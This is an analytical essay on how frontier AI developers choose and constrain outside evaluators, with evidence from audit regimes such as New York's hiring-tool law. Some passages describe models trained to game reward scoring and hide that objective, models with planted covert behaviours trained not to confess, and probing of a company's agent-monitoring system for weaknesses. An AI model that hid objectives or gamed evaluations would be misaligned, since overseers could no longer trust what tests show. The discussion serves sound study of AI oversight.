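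Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It confirmed, however, that it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports and said it removed only confidential information. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so a developer's control depends on what counts as confidential.

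The companies said they worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival. To prevent this, the parties discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both precautions are understandable, but DeAngelo's argument implies that the second would weaken evaluators' incentive to be strict. Each embedded researcher would have only one client at a time, and so no other clients' business to lose by being lenient.

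Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic published its own terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

- **Lowest tier:** evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is here, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
- **Middle tier:** evaluators receive more information and publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can challenge these publicly.
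- **Top tier:** evaluators have similar publication rights and access like an employee's. Only METR is here.

Six METR staff received office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the contents. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's embedded team cannot share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

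These are the strongest publication rights that any developer is known to have granted in 2026, and they come close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. But the tiers also give evaluators a new reason to avoid offending Anthropic, because it decides who moves up. For example, Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after seeing SecureBio's current review. There is a legitimate reason for this, since a trial period lets Anthropic find out whether a new partner can keep secrets.

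Anthropic said an evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the independence requirement as both economic and operational. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic financially, so it might pass a test of dependence, but it would still fail the researchers' stricter test, which concerns any significant business between the two. The September announcement promised embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, but in mid-October Anthropic described every partnership except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

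### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI's early terms were more restrictive. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the OpenAI devices they used never left the building. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers could not tell whether anything had been removed.

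On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It presented the agreements as supporting its promise under the White House accord to accept independent assessment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This seems to be the closest any of the six signatories had come to naming its outside auditor under the accord by early December.

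| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, October | Six staff | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR decides; narrow redactions, which it may criticise |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Anthropic must approve |
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood, July to August | One researcher each, three weeks | Code, documents and some staff, under escort | Broad summary; OpenAI could redact without readers knowing |
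| OpenAI and Apollo, November | Six people, four months | Selected models and data; OpenAI picks the staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not findings merely for being unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR, November | One large training run | Records and versions of the model from that run | METR publishes after redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce, November | Six weeks, then about eight in early 2027 | Models, documents and staff that OpenAI approves | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
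| OpenAI and Goodfire, November | Length not fixed publicly | "Deep access" to models and systems | OpenAI's researchers first; Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

Several of these terms protect the evaluators. METR sets its own priorities within the training run it is studying. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess. Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can say so.

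The evaluators still work under considerable restrictions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team and chooses which of its own staff they can interview. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms cited in the article come largely from announcements by the evaluators and OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI than an evaluation of it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi calls all four organisations good choices but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

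Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program*, 2026) that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

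### Three dismissals

These limits drew more suspicion because a month earlier, on 9 October, OpenAI had announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

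The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. Balesni recalled watching evaluators bargain with OpenAI for small improvements in access during the week of the dismissals, although Altman had already promised them employee-like access.

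Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company may have to dismiss someone who passes on secrets without permission, even to a trusted evaluator. But evaluators learn about undocumented problems mainly from staff who volunteer information, and whichever account is right, staff who have just seen a colleague lose a job after dealing with METR may volunteer less. METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with their staff, which would help, but the November agreement with Apollo went the other way.

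### Evaluators that developers did without

Developers can also choose not to be tested. In September, Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release, although the two had worked together before. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision worried officials. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes their fear that only Washington would review frontier models in future. A company might decline because of its schedule or because it prefers to share unreleased models with one government, and neither would be evaluator shopping.

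Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal body that oversees the company, can also demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports even if management has not chosen one. The Trust had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of a more powerful Anthropic model, because it refused some of their test questions and passed others to an older, weaker model. These safeguards are meant to prevent misuse, but they also mean that a tester without the developer's cooperation may end up measuring the wrong model.

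### Conflicts of interest are easier to document than shopping

Anthropic's and OpenAI's dealings with METR count against an accusation of evaluator shopping. Anthropic gave METR its deepest access five months after METR had publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's risk report. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR after METR and Redwood had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Redwood is not among OpenAI's four November partners, but that could as easily have been Redwood's choice as OpenAI's.

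Anthropic's choice of Accenture is more troubling because Accenture's conflict of interest was large and visible beforehand. But the conflict shows only that Accenture has a reason to be lenient. Proving evaluator shopping would require evidence of what Anthropic expected, such as an internal comparison of how demanding the candidates were likely to be. That kind of evidence rarely becomes public.

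The strongest evidence of pressure comes from evaluators themselves. METR and Redwood acknowledged that they had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They also wrote that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. They stood by their findings, said that the edits had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and praised the access they eventually received. Even so, two of the most independent organisations in the field catered mildly to developers without receiving a fee, softening their presentation partly so that developers would keep inviting evaluators.

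Developers' control is clearest when they restrict what an evaluator can examine. OpenAI chose METR, a demanding evaluator, and then gave it a narrower assignment than METR had asked for. A developer that does this gains the credibility of a strict evaluator while limiting what that evaluator can find. The developer may simply be protecting secrets, though, and the contract would be the same either way.

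Anthropic's arrangements may eventually allow a better test. If Accenture and METR examine the same systems in the same period with similar access, readers can compare their findings. A pattern of milder reports from Accenture would be hard to explain away, but readers can make this comparison only if both are free to publish.

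## Checkbox compliance and how it differs from shopping

Checkbox compliance is a formal pass that gives little information about safety. Even if Accenture and METR examined the same systems at Anthropic, published everything and agreed, readers might learn very little, because both might have used a test that a dangerous model passes as easily as a safe one. Shopping concerns who does the evaluating, while checkbox compliance concerns what they are assigned to test. Even a strict, honest evaluator chosen at random will produce a worthless pass if assigned the wrong question.

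In the earlier shopping example, a pass on a reasonably good test cut the chance that a model was unsafe from 10% to 2.4%. An evaluator might instead check only whether the developer has a written policy on biological weapons. If 99% of safe models and 95% of unsafe ones come from companies with such a policy, a pass cuts the chance only from 10% to 9.6%. Commissioning five evaluators would not help, since all five would read the same policy.

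To tell the two problems apart, we can ask whether the most demanding evaluator in the field would have written a more informative report on the same assignment. If so, the fault lay with the original evaluator, which was lenient or less able. If not, the fault is in the assignment. Often both are at fault, as when a developer looks for an evaluator willing to accept a narrow assignment. But nobody has to act in bad faith, since legislators can write a poor test that a developer then passes honestly.

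### How a pass loses its meaning

Evaluators often check documents because reading them is quicker than testing a system. TÜV Rheinland, for example, inspected PIP for years without testing its implants. An AI evaluator might likewise confirm that a developer has a plan for shutting down a misbehaving model, and that a senior manager signed it, without asking anyone to carry it out. Such a check is informative if it finds no plan, because a company without one probably can't respond well, but it is much less informative if it finds one.

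Criteria also tend to narrow to what is easy to check. In an afternoon, an evaluator can count how many of 500 dangerous requests a model refuses, but learning how the model fares against a patient attacker takes far longer. Even a good measurement needs a pass mark, and Faveri and colleagues ask whether it should be 50%, 80% or 81%. They want policymakers and industry to settle on thresholds for specific risks.

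Even a thorough test describes only the system the evaluator saw. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. Illinois will require an audit once a year, whereas Brundage and colleagues propose that findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. Evaluators would review slow-changing features such as safety culture periodically, return after a new release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. Kalkar and colleagues also want checks to continue after release, using evidence from real-world incidents.

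A developer that knows the tests can also train for them without cheating. Adding the test questions to a model's training data is cheating, but it is ordinary business to make the model truly better at the tested tasks while neglecting others. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, study this practice as a game in which an evaluator announces how it will score models and a developer then chooses which model to build. Society cares about many tasks, including some the evaluator has never thought of. They prove that if the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tests that leaves anything out, no scoring rule can guarantee the model that would be best for society, because the developer has no reason to work on what the tests omit. If every safeguard test is in English, for example, a developer gains nothing on the test by protecting the model against requests in Swahili.

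Finally, a certificate can be worth having for its legal benefits, regardless of what it shows. Some state laws already give certificates weight in court, and Connecticut's SB 5, a 2026 law on AI, lets evidence of anti-bias testing count in discrimination claims against employers, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Whether this encourages box-ticking depends on how closely courts examine the testing. The cheapest test will do if a judge asks only whether the employer ran one, but a shallow test offers little protection if experts can challenge its quality in court.

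### New York's mandatory bias audits

The best evidence on mandatory AI audits comes from hiring software. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that an employer may not use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote unless the tool has had a bias audit and candidates have received notice of its use. The audit must be no more than a year old, and the employer must post a summary online.

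The audit's main output is the "impact ratio", which compares how often a tool favours different groups. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Under the department's guidance, employers need not act on the outcome, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer whose tool scores 0.3 therefore satisfies Local Law 144 by publishing that number, though it might lose a discrimination case under other laws.

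For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues trained 155 students to search employers' websites as job applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Among 391 employers, the students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

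The remaining employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool does, so two employers using identical software could reach opposite conclusions if one gave the score more weight. An employer with no report might have no such tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might have hidden the results. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

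Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but employers had a clear incentive to, because the maximum fine for not publishing was about $547,500 a year and a discrimination case could cost far more.

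Hiding audits is selective disclosure, a form of shopping. A later study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found checkbox compliance in the audits that employers did publish. The researchers collected every published audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure because each audit contains many ratios, and only one has to be low for the audit to count.

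Some audits did not measure the tool at all. The law lets an auditor use "test data" when there are too few real candidates, and 16% of the reports did. In some of these, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the midpoint, so the impact ratios come out close to 1 whatever the real tool does. A reader learns nothing about the tool from such an audit, even if the auditor is independent and the arithmetic is correct.

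Real data had gaps too. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the law lets auditors leave those applicants out of the ratios. Consider a tool that advances 100 of 200 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants did not state their race, and all were Black and rejected, the true ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues ran this worst-case calculation wherever audits disclosed the number of applicants with missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The calculation assumes that all these applicants belonged to one group, which is unlikely. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

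The prescribed measurement also fits some tools badly. For software that scores candidates, auditors report how often members of each group score above the median. But an employer may interview only the top 5%, and two groups that score above the median equally often can reach the top 5% at very different rates.

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), draws on interviews with 17 auditors and other practitioners. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", because the city gave almost no guidance on selecting data. The interviewee's firm would never do this, but the rules would not have exposed a firm that did. Another described a client that had no records of applicants' gender and assumed half were women. Some employers had a different internal department do the audit and called it independent.

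*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Local Law 144 therefore fixed the formula but gave auditors discretion over the data that went into it. The formula was routine enough to automate, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes compliance software that their auditing firm built. Automation makes results easier to reproduce, but it does not make the formula a better measure of discrimination.

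The regulator's enforcement also became a box-ticking exercise. Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and had not received many complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its workbook for such reviews or its arrangement for getting advice from the city's technology office.

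The comptroller's staff also phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools. The hotline misrouted 75% of them, and those complaints never reached the department. Many applicants would also not have known that an employer had used a tool to assess them. For both reasons, the shortage of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying.

The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations and promised to interview companies and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicted that the department would generally enforce more aggressively, citing a new commissioner and more money and staff.

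Some of this does not apply to frontier AI. Employers usually rent hiring software, so their auditors had to persuade a separate vendor to hand over data, whereas a frontier developer holds the records itself. Frontier developers will also find it harder to argue that a law doesn't cover them, at least in Illinois, which uses thresholds for computing power and revenue. But frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of the impact ratio, so evaluators have more room to choose a convenient measure. The dangers are also much rarer than hiring decisions, and data from real use will reveal less about them.

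### Platform audits and management certificates

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, is stricter in several ways. Since 2024, it has required yearly independent audits of the largest platforms and search engines (*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, 2025). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, the platform pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not have sold the platform other services in the previous year. Each audit ends in an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. After either of the last two, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

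The Digital Services Act requires a platform to respond to a negative audit opinion, whereas an employer under Local Law 144 could publish a terrible number and do nothing. But the Act asks auditors to judge both simple duties, such as having a contact point for users, and open-ended ones, such as taking "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against large-scale risks, including harm to elections and public health. An auditor could confirm dozens of simple duties in the time it takes to judge whether one measure is effective, so a long report of positive findings might contain only a thin answer to the most important question, whether the measures against large-scale risks work. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) observes that laws on both sides of the Atlantic are often vague about what "auditing" an AI system means, and cites the Digital Services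 Act among its examples.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, instead sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. An outside body can certify that a company follows it, much as TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system. The auditor checks whether the company has an AI policy, assigns responsibility for it, assesses risks and corrects its mistakes. Faveri and colleagues explain that a standard might examine the organisation rather than the technology because AI systems differ so much between industries that a single performance standard can be impractical.

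The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and sets its own objectives for AI, so two certified companies may have very different ideas of acceptable risk. A hospital buying software from a certified company can reasonably infer that somebody there is responsible for handling errors, but not that the software gives correct answers. A frontier developer could hold the certificate while selling a model that helps people make weapons, provided it had assessed the risk by its own procedures and accepted it. The Illinois audits may have the same weakness, since they measure a developer partly against a safety framework it wrote itself.

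Management certificates are still useful when the danger comes from how a company behaves. An evaluator has to examine the organisation to find out whether staff would report a dangerous model and whether anyone would listen. Certification becomes checkbox compliance when a buyer or a court treats it as an assessment of the model.

### Detailed checklists or open judgement

A detailed checklist gives an evaluator less room to be lenient than open judgement does, but it makes box-ticking easier. This trade-off arises, for example, when a developer has to show that customers cannot get help from its model in making a biological weapon.

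In the checklist version, the rules list 500 dangerous requests and require the model to refuse at least 98% of them. Any competent evaluator will get nearly the same result, and a friendly one can't turn 90% into 98% without lying. A regulator could repeat the test in a day. But the developer can obtain the list, or guess most of it, and train the model to refuse those requests and similar ones. The model might still answer someone who splits a dangerous request into 20 innocent questions. The pass mark is also misleading, because an attacker can keep trying. If each rewording had an independent 2% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 50 would succeed at least once 64% of the time.

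In the judgement version, three specialists get four weeks to attack the model however they like and report whether its safeguards are adequate. They try splitting up requests, using other languages and inventing stories. After 30 hours, one of them gets a useful answer. A lenient evaluator could truthfully write that the safeguards greatly raise the effort an attacker needs, and a strict one could truthfully write that they failed. Unconscious bias of the kind Moore and colleagues found in auditors also has the most room to affect the result in this version.

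Which version is safer therefore depends partly on who picks the evaluator. When developers pick their own evaluators, they gain more from a friendly one in the judgement version, so checklists make more sense. If someone else picks, regulators can allow more judgement.

The rules can also fix some parts of the evaluation and leave others open. For example, they could state that the safeguards fail if three people with specified skills get a complete answer to any of ten secret tasks within 40 hours, and let the evaluators choose their methods of attack. The evaluators could no longer redefine failure afterwards, but they could still attack half-heartedly. Requiring them to log their hours and everything they tried would make that easier to spot. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar, with a standard process inside which evaluators choose their methods and widen the scope when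 problems appear. But they would also let evaluators define the metrics and criteria, which protects against developers choosing convenient ones but gives a lenient evaluator more freedom.

Local Law 144 shows that rules can specify the wrong parts of an audit. The city prescribed the calculation, which few auditors would have got badly wrong, but left open the choice of data, on which the results depended.

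### Making evaluations go deeper

Readers could tell how deep an evaluation went from the AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues. A check of written policies and a four-week attack on the model could no longer both appear as "independently evaluated". Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level, AAL-1, as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-2, evaluators would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want early trials of AAL-3 and AAL-4, but until these levels are feasible, no developer can buy an evaluation that would reliably detect serious deception on its part.

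A level can also become a box to tick. If a law required AAL-2, developers would have a reason to meet its definition with as little effort as possible, for instance by handing over 10,000 documents that nobody has time to read. Somebody would have to check that the evaluator's work deserved the label, which quality grades for evaluators are meant to do. A label for depth also doesn't make a test useful if it tests for the wrong danger.

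Another remedy is to let evaluators report that the evidence was insufficient. An evaluator that may answer only "pass" or "fail" after four days of testing has to guess, and a guess that favours the client does the evaluator less harm. METR in effect reported insufficient evidence in its review of Anthropic's claim about automated research. The Digital Services Act also allows for this answer, but an auditor who can't reach an opinion on some point must explain why in the report.

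Under such a rule, New York's auditors would have withheld a clean result wherever missing applicants could have pushed a ratio below 0.8. In audits that disclosed missing data, this would have affected as many as 70% of the ratios, or 28% on the milder assumption. The rule would also have given employers a reason to collect better data.

A finding of "insufficient evidence" has to carry a consequence for the developer. Otherwise, a developer that expects to fail will prefer that finding and can obtain it by withholding records. The finding therefore needs to be paired with Brundage and colleagues' proposal to count unjustified refusals of access against the company. When evidence is missing because of immature science rather than secrecy, the fairer consequence might be a deadline for a second attempt, with the uncertainty stated prominently in the meantime.

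Evaluators can also withhold the date or content of a test. The comptroller's phone calls to the New York hotline worked because nobody there knew the complaints were tests. An AI evaluator with an ordinary customer account could test a public product the same way, and an embedded evaluator could choose which week's internal records to read without notice. A developer would then find it harder to prepare a well-behaved system for the inspector, much as PIP prepared for TÜV Rheinland's announced visits.

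Randomising the content has a firmer theoretical basis. In Truong and colleagues' simplest scheme, the evaluator picks one task at random from a private collection and scores the model only on that. The developer can't know which task will come up, so its best strategy is to do well on every task it thinks might. The loss to society is at most proportional to the gap between the tasks the developer expects and those that matter to the public. A well-informed developer may prepare for dangers the evaluator has never heard of, because it can't rule out being tested on them.

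A score from one task is very noisy. Truong and colleagues show that the noise shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tasks, but the developer learns from every task it sees. They derive an upper bound on the damage from this learning, which rises in proportion to *m*/(*m* + *N*), where *m* is the number of tasks the developer has seen so far and *N* is the number of all possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and 10 per test, the bound reaches 9% of its maximum after ten tests. With 100 tasks per test, each score is about three times as precise, but the bound reaches 50% of its maximum after ten tests.

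Frontier developers may learn faster than the model assumes, because evaluators often run their tests on the developer's computers, where staff could read every question. Contracts can forbid this, but outsiders would struggle to verify that nobody looked. Keeping the collection secret also makes it harder for other scientists to check that the questions are good. Truong and colleagues conclude that drawing repeatedly from the same collection, however large, eventually teaches the developer what to expect. Evaluators have to keep finding tasks they missed, using outside evidence such as reports of harm from real use.

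## Rating the evaluators

Secret tasks and unannounced checks help only if the evaluator uses them well, and readers of a report usually can't tell whether it did. Government ratings of evaluators, which Anthropic has proposed, could help readers judge. No agency was rating AI evaluators in December 2026, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting them exist yet. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) called for a new body to accredit evaluators.

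Financial auditing has much more experience with this. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 and the SEC oversees, inspects American audit firms and publishes what it finds.

### What a grade could decide

Ratings could determine who is allowed to evaluate. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could penalise a developer whose evaluator was not sufficiently qualified, and it might use a rating system, among other methods, to judge qualifications. Kalkar and colleagues want approval to cover only specific kinds of work, so that an evaluator approved to assess AI tutors could not automatically assess hacking ability. Under their proposal, an oversight body would review samples of each evaluator's work and accept it, accept it with corrections or declare it materially deficient. An evaluator with unsupported conclusions would have to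 redo the analysis at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments while the body reconsidered its approval.

A grade could also decide which evaluators examine the riskiest models, if someone other than the developer makes the assignments.

Or the agency could publish the grades and let readers act on them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of evaluators now rather than wait for an official body, with reports at least every quarter. The assessors would check whether an evaluator's report gives enough detail for someone with similar access to repeat the work, and whether different evaluators reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If AI companies supplied much of the money, though, the assessors would also have a conflict of interest.

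Published grades do affect decisions in auditing. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019) found that after an auditor received a report with no deficiencies, its clients raised extra outside capital equal to 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. The directors who oversee a company's auditor also use the reports to compare audit firms, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. A frontier developer's customers have less reason to look up its evaluator's grade, because much of the risk falls on other people.

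### Reports, working papers and incidents

Anthropic gives published reasoning as an example of a criterion, and it is the easiest evidence to grade. A rater can check whether the conclusions follow from the tests and whether the evaluator admits what it could not examine. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report would probably score well, since it explained why the evidence did not support Anthropic's claim. But an evaluator could also publish a well-argued report that omits a serious flaw it found. Grading public reasoning also favours evaluators whose contracts let them publish more freely. In their work with Anthropic, METR can publish its reasoning, while SecureBio needs the company's approval.

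An inspector with access to working papers (test logs, interview notes, drafts and correspondence) can see what the evaluator left out. Comparing an early draft with the final report would show whether a finding became milder after the client read it. Brundage and colleagues go further and suggest that a second evaluator repeat the work with the same access. This is expensive, and the second evaluator may share the first one's blind spots.

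Later incidents are hard to interpret, though they seem like the fairest evidence because no report can erase them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the settings where the tests took place. A model may therefore misbehave even after a careful evaluation. The developer may also have ignored the evaluator's warning, so a rater would have to read the original report before blaming anyone.

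| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasoning | Weak arguments and unstated limits | Omitted findings and confidential work |
| Working papers | Skipped tests and softened findings | Dangers the inspector doesn't think of either |
| Planted flaws | Lack of skill | Leniency towards paying clients |
| Later incidents | Failures in real use | Most failures, because few lead to a visible incident |

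### Planting flaws for evaluators to find

Forensic laboratories take proficiency tests, in which an outside organisation sends them samples whose correct results it already knows. Kalkar and colleagues want similar tests for AI evaluators. Where possible, the tests would look like ordinary work, so that evaluators could not make a special effort on them.

A 2025 exercise shows what such a test might look like. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored it, and to hide this objective when questioned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. This is encouraging, but the exercise produced only one result per team, and a team that has learned the answer can't take the same test again.

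Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of 56 models with planted flaws. The flaws were 14 behaviours, including flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, and trained the models in two ways not to confess. An AI agent then played the evaluator, questioning each model and submitting ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent passed if any guess was right.

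The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. The agent's success rate, averaged across its sets of tools, was 51% on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest. If a rater gave one evaluator the easy models and another the hard ones, the difference in their scores would reflect the models' difficulty rather than the evaluators' skill.

Even with identical models, the choice of flaws can reverse a ranking. When models deferred to users who were wrong, the agent identified the behaviour in 41 of 64 attempts with transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool, but in only 17 without them. When models withheld information from users who might harm animals, the agent identified the behaviour in 37 of 64 attempts with the transcripts and 60 without. A rater who used only one of these behaviours would pick the wrong method for the other, which supports Kalkar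 and colleagues' case for approving evaluators by type of work.

Proficiency tests also need models without planted flaws, because if every test model has a flaw, an evaluator that always reports one will look perfect. One technique in *AuditBench*, meant to make models more honest, often led them to admit to misbehaviour they did not have. High scores may not carry over to real work either. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted flaws may be easier to find than those that emerge in ordinary training. They have also released their models, so the set is good for practice but unsuitable for a secret exam.

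Proficiency tests measure an evaluator's skill, but evaluator shopping is mostly about how willing an evaluator is to report what it finds. An evaluator might find every planted flaw in an exam and still soften its report for a client worth $20 million. To detect that, the rater would have to secretly include an altered model in a real evaluation. The rater would need the developer's help, and the developer could warn an evaluator it liked. The rater could reduce this risk by telling only a few of the developer's staff and choosing the date itself, but the secret would be hard to keep among so few companies.

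### How many tests a fair grade takes

If one evaluator misses 10% of planted flaws and another misses 30%, the worse one would still match or beat the better one about 19% of the time when each takes ten tests.

Statisticians usually want no more than a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting one that is. For two evaluators with true miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *p̄* as the average of the two, the number of tests each must take is approximately

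*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For miss rates of 10% and 30%, this gives about 60 tests each. The number rises steeply as the evaluators become more alike:

| True miss rates | Tests needed for each evaluator |
|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 20 |
| 10% and 30% | 62 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 10% and 15% | 686 |

Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a basic evaluation at $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, 60 proficiency tests would cost $18 million to $36 million per evaluator. A proficiency test can be much smaller than a basic evaluation, but a very short one shows little about how an evaluator handles a month-long investigation.

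Real evaluations happen too rarely to provide a large enough sample. If six developers each had two evaluations a year and six evaluators shared them equally, each evaluator would take 30 years to complete 60. Catastrophes are even rarer. If a careless evaluator's clients caused one in 2% of years and a careful evaluator's clients in 1%, a rater would need about 2,300 years of records on each evaluator to tell the two apart.

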